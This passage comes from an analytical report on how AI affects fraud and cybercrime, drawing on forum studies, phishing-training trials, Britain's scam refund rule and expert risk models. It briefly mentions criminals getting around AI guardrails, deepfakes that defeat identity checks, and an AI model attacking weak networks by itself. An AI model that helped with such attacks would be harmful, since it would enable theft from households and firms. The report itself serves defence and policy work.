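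This could turn an increase in the number of crimes into an increase in their size. Suppose that a scammer chats with 1,000 people a month and 20 of them pay $50 each, which makes $1,000. Then many rivals enter the market, and only ten people pay. The scammer can get back to $1,000 by automating chats with 2,000 people, which crowds the market further. Or the scammer can concentrate on 50 people and persuade five of them to pay $200 each. The income is the same, but there are a quarter as many victims as at the start and each loses four times as much.

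It isn't clear how common this response is. The evidence is a limited set of conversations, many about customers who knowingly paid for sexual content. Hughes and colleagues had no data on what victims paid before and after.

### Where people mention AI on Dread

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied a single forum, Dread, whereas Hughes and colleagues looked across many. Dread is modelled on Reddit and reached through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. The researchers collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine Dread communities between February 2018 and January 2026. They grouped the communities into six stages of fraud and searched for 32 AI-related terms.

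| Stage | Main subject | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen card data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Bank fraud | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Money laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |
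| All | | 373,024 | 1,102 | 0.30% |

The hacking community accounted for 62% of the AI mentions. Even there, only about one post or comment in 96 mentioned AI, although Sundriyal and colleagues write that AI "saturates" the communities where people share knowledge.

The communities for execution and extraction mentioned AI just eight times between them, partly because few people post there. If they had mentioned AI at the same rate as the communities for stolen data, fraud methods and forged documents, they would have mentioned it about 25 times. AI therefore seems to come up less often in the later stages, though the gap is smaller than in the raw counts. It also came up later, first appearing in the bank fraud community 18 months after ChatGPT's release and in the laundering community after 27 months.

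The search terms were mostly product names and technical expressions and didn't include "AI" on its own, so they could miss a launderer who wrote about "using AI" without naming a product. A mention also doesn't show that anyone used AI, let alone made money with it.

### Cashing out as a bottleneck

Cashing out, which in bank fraud often requires money mules, seems to take more discussion than other parts of a fraud. Posts in Dread's laundering community received a median of four comments, the highest of any stage. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that each case may need its own solution, depending on the source of the money and the country, or that people check plans carefully because they can lose everything if they make a mistake. Either would make cashing out hard to automate. But they also suggest that members of a small community may be more inclined to answer each other, and their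 data don't show which explanation is right.

Few people on Dread seem to both steal money and launder it. Only 259 accounts were active in both the bank fraud and laundering communities, compared with about 892 expected if users had chosen communities at random. Some criminals may use separate accounts for separate jobs, which would hide some of the overlap. If few do, most thieves need a partner to launder the proceeds, and a coding assistant can't provide a partner they can trust.

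A shortage of money mules limits the number of thefts, but it can also make each theft larger, just as a shortage of senior staff can in a long scam. Suppose a gang can move money through 100 mule accounts a month, with a limit of $5,000 each, and AI increases its supply of hacked bank accounts from 200 to 1,000. The gang can still empty only 100 hacked accounts a month and take at most $500,000, but it can now choose the 100 with the most money, so the average loss rises towards $5,000.

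The same bottleneck can limit the losses in very large frauds, as it did at Fideuram.

AI might ease the bottleneck in cashing out by helping criminals open accounts to receive the money. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges must verify customers' identities, often by comparing a live image of someone's face with an identity document. A criminal who can fool this check with a deepfake doesn't have to recruit a money mule. ReliaQuest found that the most practically advanced discussions it reviewed were about deepfakes and ways around identity checks, and one seller asked $800 for face-swapping software. On Dread, the communities for forged documents mentioned AI four times as often, relative to their size, as the laundering community did. So some of AI's contribution to cashing out may appear in discussions of identity fraud rather than laundering.

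If the gang in the example opened another 100 accounts this way, it could steal from twice as many people. The average loss would probably fall, because the gang would already have emptied the richest accounts.

### From talk to behaviour

Two headlines from 2026 give opposite accounts of criminal AI use. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* describes the research by Hughes and colleagues. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) covers the *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), in which the security company Flashpoint counted more than 22 million posts from the first half of 2026 that discussed or advertised AI for crime.

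Hughes and colleagues argue that when a criminal method works, people start selling tools and guides for it, so the lack of such a market for AI suggests that it has changed little. Flashpoint interprets the lack of public discussion differently. It says criminals now run models on their own machines and no longer need to ask for help on forums.

A decline in forum discussion can mean that criminals' methods have matured or that the tools disappointed them. Hughes and colleagues interpret a decline in threads about AI-written articles as a probable sign of maturity, but they attribute declining interest in dark AI to disappointment. They have some evidence for this distinction, because people reported early successes with articles but mostly complained about dark AI. Flashpoint's total includes repeated advertising, so it isn't a count of criminals who use AI. The company also sells access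 to intelligence from closed channels, which gives it a commercial reason to stress how much happens there.

Forum members aren't a representative sample of criminals either. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues, 2026) used a leaked database from the forum Nulled.io covering January 2015 to May 2016. Only 37.5% of the people who started threads openly discussed crime in an opening post. Some of the others were probably hiding what they did, but some may not have been criminals. A beginner who fails to write malware with ChatGPT could be a curious teenager who would never have used the malware.

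People may also save their most useful information for private conversations. In the Nulled.io data, users who wrote more ambiguous opening posts were more likely to send private messages. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) describes a bot that asked questions on Dread and another forum. Some users preferred to continue in private chats, where they revealed more.

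Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out invitation-only groups, larger criminal organisations and people who communicate only in private. Scam compounds are a serious omission because their workers also use ChatGPT. A compound can train its own staff, so it has little need for advice from a public forum. The large scam operations that buy from AI vendors may be missing for the same reason.

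Hughes and colleagues reply that discoveries rarely stay secret for long. If skilled groups had found something that transformed their work, others would have started selling versions of it. Some communities may have moved to Telegram or Discord, but the researchers say the forums are still large enough that useful methods would spread to them. They also point out that people talk about AI where it helps, such as in bot farming.

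This reply is more convincing for some methods than for others. A tool developer earns money by advertising, but a scammer whose method stops working once others copy it has good reason to keep it secret. The saturation that Hughes and colleagues describe makes secrecy more valuable. One forum member said in 2023 that the few who succeed would never want to draw attention to their work.

There were also signs of a market in 2026. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that offers to hire or work with AI specialists had increased since January. ReliaQuest found a developer charging $1,500 to over $8,000 for custom AI systems, and several people offering to help build an AI call centre. These advertisements show that criminals are willing to spend money on AI, but not that the buyers earn it back. Sophos didn't test the products it described, and noted that sellers use the AI label to make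 existing hacking tools more attractive.

One product in Sophos's survey could make individual break-ins more harmful. In March 2026, a group announced Leak Bazaar, a marketplace that supposedly uses machine learning to sort stolen company data so customers can buy only the parts they want. If it works, thieves could make money from files that were once too tedious to search, and victims could suffer further fraud or blackmail.

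AI could also increase the number of attempted crimes without making criminals more skilled. Many forum members worried about losing legitimate programming work to AI, and the University of Edinburgh warns that such losses could push them and others further into cybercrime.

The forum data in Hughes and colleagues' study end on 10 July 2026, before the rise in attacks with AI agents that British officials reported that autumn. The researchers had allowed that a major innovation might eventually spread. ARTEX, which was used in many of the attacks, partly fits their account, because criminals took a ready-made security tool instead of inventing their own. But it also weakens their finding that AI had barely disrupted hacking, because people with little expertise can use it. ARTEX is still some way from replacing a whole gang, because it automates the break-in but not the money laundering.

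## What each pattern implies for defence

Few defences affect every part of the loss formula, so anyone with a fixed budget for fighting crime has to choose which part to target. That choice depends on what AI is changing.

| If AI mainly brings | Defences that address it |
|---|---|
| More attempts | Filters, limits on new accounts and phone numbers, action against accounts that receive stolen money |
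| A higher success rate | Logins that a false website can't capture, less personal data within reach of criminals |
| Larger losses per incident | Call-back checks, approval by two people, payment limits and delays, backups, separated networks |
| More victims of moderate means | Protection that households and small firms get without asking for it |

### Making attempts more expensive

Filters that judge an email by its wording do poorly on tailored messages. The Braunschweig filter missed all but one of the test emails. But senders also need accounts, phone numbers and web addresses, and AI doesn't make those free. If a sending account costs $5 and the provider closes it after 100 messages, the account adds five cents to each message, which more than doubles the cost of a four-cent AI-tailored email. Guardrails also raise the cost of an attempt, at least for criminals who can't easily get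 around them.

Banks can also target the accounts that receive stolen money. If cashing out is the bottleneck, losing a money mule's account may disrupt a gang more than losing an email account.

### Phishing training in a hospital

Many organisations try to lower the success rate by sending staff simulated phishing emails and showing a lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month trial of this training, run in 2023 on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large Californian healthcare provider.

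The hospital randomly assigned staff to five groups of about 3,950. Everyone received one test email a month. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page, while those in the other four groups saw a lesson. The lesson was either a page of text or an interactive exercise, and it was either general or about the email they had just fallen for.

Across the ten emails in the trial, an average of about 13.8% of the control group and about 12% of the trained groups clicked, a gap of 1.7 percentage points. Training lowered the odds of a click by 9.5% (confidence interval 5% to 14%) after adjustment for differences such as which email people received. The effect is probably real but small. At these rates, an attacker who emails ten employees has a 77% chance of at least one click if they are untrained and 72% if they are trained.

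The choice of email affected the click rate far more than training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of staff had clicked at least once. In Braunschweig, AI tailoring raised the click rate by about 4.5 points, more than twice the reduction from training in the hospital, though the two workforces may differ.

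More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. People who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who hadn't, but each completed text lesson was associated with 18.5% higher odds. The lessons may not have caused these differences, because people chose whether to finish them. Careful people may be more likely to complete a lesson, and only people who keep clicking get the chance to complete several. Ho and colleagues reply that if carefulness alone explained the interactive result, people who finished text lessons should also have clicked less, and they didn't.

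The hospital also required a yearly security course. How recently someone had taken it made no significant difference to whether they clicked.

An earlier trial at a large company, described in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), found no benefit from giving people lessons after they clicked on a phishing email. In the trained half of the workforce, 801 people fell for two or more emails, compared with 647 in the untrained half. A follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), did find a small improvement. But Ho and colleagues point out that people who got the lessons did no better than people who only got emails warning them of consequences if they failed again. Regular reminders may therefore provide most of the benefit at much lower cost.

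The headline of UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* is slightly too strong, since the lessons did prevent some clicks. The trial also tested only whether people clicked. Training finance staff to phone a supplier before changing its bank details might work better, because they don't have to recognise a fake.

### Logins that don't depend on spotting a fake

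Passkeys and physical security keys protect an account even when its owner believes a phishing email. The device holds a secret key for each website and uses it to answer a one-time challenge. The answer is tied to the site's real address, so a fake site can't use it to log in. Passwords and texted codes lack this protection because the user can type them into a fake site, which passes them on to the real one.

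If an organisation requires passkeys and switches off passwords, a better phishing email should produce more clicks but few additional stolen logins. Attackers can still infect a computer and take over an open session. They can also phone the help desk in a cloned voice and ask it to register a new device, so the procedure for lost devices needs to be as strict as the login. Passkeys also don't protect someone whom a scammer persuades to log in to their own bank and send money.

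Removing personal data from the web may help less. In Braunschweig, it would at best have cut the click rate for AI-tailored emails from 10.4% to 5.9%, the rate for generic ones. Data held by companies can be more dangerous, as in the Coinbase case.

### Britain's reimbursement rule

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which customers are tricked into sending money themselves. The sending and receiving firms split each refund equally, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. They can refuse a customer who ignored warnings or otherwise took too little care, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

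Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), compares losses in the rule's first year with those from April to December 2023, before firms had begun to prepare. Monthly losses were about 21% lower, a reduction of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell 12%, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700.

Dividing losses by the number of payments gives a drop of about 10% in the average scam payment, so payments seem to have become both fewer and smaller. The estimate is rough because the losses include scams reported within six months, while the payments include only those reported within three. Frontier Economics also found some evidence that fraudsters had begun asking for several small payments instead of one large one, which would shrink the average payment even if each victim lost as much as before.

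The rule applied to all firms at once, which left no control group, so Frontier Economics looked at which firms improved most. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut it by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. This fits the theory, since the first group had the most to lose from paying half of each refund. But firms with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next even without a new rule.

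Interviews make the link more convincing. One firm called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls, which included holding risky payments for checks. It said its losses were about half what it had forecast. Because firms introduced holds, warnings and better monitoring together, the review can't show how much the holds achieved on their own.

The PSR said that the number of scams had fallen by nearly 35,000 "due to the policy", which is more than its own review supports. In the review, 35,000 is roughly the number of scam payments per month after the rule began, so the regulator may have mistaken the new monthly total for the reduction.

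Some fraud probably moved elsewhere, since losses from scam payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Payment firms also spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. Subtracting that from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics then added £18 million for scams that victims hadn't yet reported, and subtracted the whole £39 million increase in losses from payments abroad. That harsher calculation gives a result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the rule was worth having, because fraud would probably have grown without it, partly through AI.

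Refunds matter a great deal to customers, but they aren't part of this saving because they move the loss from the customer to the payment firms. PSR (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of the money lost to scams covered by the rule in its first 18 months, or £316 million. The regulator saw no sign of a significant change in how much care people took, although critics had worried that people would be less careful if they expected a refund.

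Some of the people Frontier Economics interviewed objected that the rule puts the cost on payment firms, although much of the fraud starts on online platforms and telephone networks. The companies that run those platforms and networks are better placed to reduce the number of attempts. According to PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), a formal consultation on the policy is due in December 2026.

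### Limiting the largest losses

In a call-back check, an employee who gets an unusual request hangs up and rings the supposed caller on a number the company already has. This works however good the imitation is. If a company makes 20 unusual payments a week and each call takes five minutes, the checks take 100 minutes a week.

Approval by two people works only if the second person checks independently. At Fideuram, the fraudsters had deceived the head of finance as well as the chairman, so a second signature might have added no protection. Payment limits and delays depend less on anyone's judgement. If Arup had held every payment to a new account until someone called head office, the fraud might have ended before the first transfer.

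For ransomware, the ransom is often the smaller part of the loss. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a successful attack on a firm with 75 to 250 employees costs it about $815,000. Recovery, including lost business, makes up $650,000 of that, and the other $165,000 is the average ransom, with the 70% of victims who pay nothing counted as zero. A firm that refuses to pay therefore still bears most of the cost unless it can restore its systems quickly.

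Backups help only if the intruder can't reach them and the firm has tested them. Murray and colleagues cite a supplier's figure that 58% of backups fail during recovery. Even a perfect backup won't stop a criminal from publishing stolen files. Separating the network into parts limits how much an intruder can steal or encrypt.

### Protection by default

If AI makes ordinary households and small firms worth attacking, it is little use to recommend precautions that only large companies can afford. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that 17% of small businesses encrypt their data, and a British report that a tenth of devices may still lack a security update four months after its release. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, concluded that Claude Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access. (The test networks had no staff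 watching for intruders, which made them easier targets than many real ones.)

Suppliers can change this for all their customers at once by installing updates automatically, making passkeys the normal way to log in and keeping a copy of each customer's files where an intruder can't delete it. Automatic protection matters for households too. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the British refund rule, and only half of scam victims asked for their money back. A bank that blocks a scam payment also protects people who would never have claimed a refund.

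Defaults can still leave gaps in protection between providers. Frontier Economics found that the share of scam losses refunded ranged from 21% at one firm to 94% at another. Part of that range comes from how firms recorded their data, but some customers were clearly better protected than others.

### Expert models of AI's effect

Statistics on past crime arrive late, so some researchers ask experts to estimate how AI will change each part of the risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general method. Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. They split the number of attempts in two:

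yearly harm = criminal groups × attempts per group × success rate × harm per success

One model covers ransomware gangs of about ten people who break into medium-sized firms through flaws in web software. Without AI, it assumes ten gangs, 200 attempts per gang, a success rate of 6.4% and about $0.8 million of harm per success, which comes to $102 million a year. The success rate is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as 65% for moving through the network and 80% for encrypting the files.

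The researchers then estimated how each factor would change if criminals had AI that could solve particular tasks from two hacking tests. They considered the best AI of late 2025 and a stronger system that could solve all the tasks. These are the most likely values:

| | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
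| Ransom, if the victim pays | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives 29% more attempts with the AI of late 2025 and about 120% more with the stronger system. The recovery cost rises by only 8% and 17%. In this scenario, AI increases the number of attempts by a much larger percentage than the recovery cost per attack.

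The other models don't all show the same pattern. No single factor accounted for most of the increase in harm across the nine models, and Murray and colleagues conclude that AI helps with both quantity and quality. In the ransomware models, AI led more gangs to attack small firms but had little effect on how many attacked large ones. That fits the view that AI spreads attacks to victims with less to steal.

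These numbers are much less certain than they look. The estimate of ten gangs comes from a chain of assumptions: about 700 groups and individuals carry out ransomware attacks, 200 of them are gangs of the right size, 80 of those attack firms like these, 32 of those both steal and encrypt data, and ten of those get in through software flaws. The researchers' own range is one to 40 gangs.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the estimates in the AI columns while playing five invented specialists. Nine human experts estimated the same scenario and generally expected far larger increases in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. One of them, however, gave a figure for AI-assisted crime that was a third of the figure without AI, perhaps because they had overlooked the baseline. The model's own estimates of total harm with late-2025 AI ranged from $9 million to $1.7 billion.

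The estimates of severity are especially weak. Neither hacking test measures skill at negotiating a ransom, so Murray and colleagues used tasks that involve cryptography as a stand-in, and they say ransom size probably has little to do with either test. They also assume that defenders don't respond to AI with new precautions. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula to propose common safety limits for AI companies. In its main calculation, AI increases the number of attempts and, for some kinds of attack, the success rate, while the harm per success stays fixed. The researchers chose these inputs as illustrations, so the result isn't evidence that AI leaves severity unchanged.

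People disagree about whether to break the risk into factors. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that multiplying the number of attackers by a success rate and a loss is less informative than asking experts directly what they expect. Small errors in each factor do multiply. Murray and colleagues answer that separate numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. Separate numbers are also more useful for choosing a defence, because a forecast of total harm doesn't show whether to buy better filters or better backups. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, lists validating such models among the unsolved problems.

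### The same money spent in two ways

Suppose a group of firms loses $20 million a year to 1,000 frauds and can afford one of two measures. Better filters and logins would prevent 30% of frauds of every size. Payment limits with call-back checks would prevent no frauds but would cap each loss at $50,000.

Suppose 1,000 frauds cost $20 million in total. If losses are fairly evenly spread, 500 frauds might cost $10,000 each, 400 might cost $20,000 each and 100 might cost $70,000 each. If losses are heavy-tailed, 900 might cost $2,000 each, 90 might cost $20,000 each, nine might cost $600,000 each and one might cost $11 million.

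| Yearly loss | Evenly spread | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| No new measure | $20 million | $20 million |
| 30% fewer frauds | $14 million | $14 million on average |
| No loss above $50,000 | $18 million | $4.1 million |

Capping losses is better than preventing frauds if more than 30% of all the money lost is lost above the cap. That share is 10% in the first case, so prevention is better, and almost 80% in the second, so capping losses is far better.

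The $14 million in the heavy-tailed case is also an average, and no single year would produce it. The filters have a 30% chance of stopping the $11 million fraud. Losses are about $17.3 million if they miss it and about $6.3 million if they stop it.

In practice, the call-back checks sometimes fail to cap a large loss. In the heavy-tailed case, they still save more than the filters if they stop at least 38% of the money lost above $50,000. They may be least reliable in the largest frauds, where criminals have the most reason to prepare a false confirmation.

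A small firm that relies on its own records could easily choose the wrong defence. If it suffers ten frauds a year from the heavy-tailed group, it has a 90% chance of seeing no loss above $50,000 in a given year, and the cap will then look like a waste of money. Using statistical models can lead to the same mistake. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) warns that the log-normal distribution, which analysts often use for cyber losses, understates the extreme tail.

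AI could change which defence saves more without making any existing fraud worse. Suppose it adds new tailored frauds of $10,000 each to the heavy-tailed group. The cap doesn't affect these, so it still saves $15.9 million. If the same budget still prevents 30% of frauds, the filters save an average of $3,000 per new fraud, and they save more than the cap once there are more than about 3,300 new frauds.

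### Rare large losses or common small ones

One reason to concentrate on rare large losses is that a few incidents can account for most of the money lost. The organisations that can lose tens of millions are also fairly easy to identify, and checking their biggest payments is cheap compared with protecting every household. Some large incidents also do damage that no refund can repair. One of the attacks that Murray and colleagues modelled would cut off electricity to about a million customers. They suggest that decision-makers may care more about the chance of exceeding a certain level of harm than about the average.

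One argument for putting common crimes first is that the same loss hurts some victims more than others. Losing $10,000 of its $20,000 in savings hurts a family more than losing $10 million hurts a company with $1 billion in assets. Victims are also least likely to report small crimes, so official loss figures understate the importance of these crimes.

Non-financial harms strengthen this case. Frontier Economics lists distress, anxiety, shame and loss of trust among the effects of scams, but leaves them out of its calculation because it couldn't reliably price them. These harms don't shrink in proportion to the sum stolen. Someone who pays a blackmailer $200 to keep an intimate picture private may suffer more than someone who loses $20,000 to a false invoice.

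Putting a dollar value on these harms can change which defence is better in the invented example. With heavy-tailed losses, the cap saves $9.9 million more than the filters but leaves 300 more people or firms defrauded. The filters are better only if sparing one victim is worth more than $33,000 beyond the money lost. That seems too much for a $2,000 invoice fraud against a company, but it may not be for a romance scam or the theft of medical records.

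The two kinds of defence can be funded separately. A company that could lose $10 million has good reason to pay for its own call-back checks. A household can't make a telephone network block scam calls or a bank close a money mule's account, and without rules like Britain's, networks and banks bear little of the loss.
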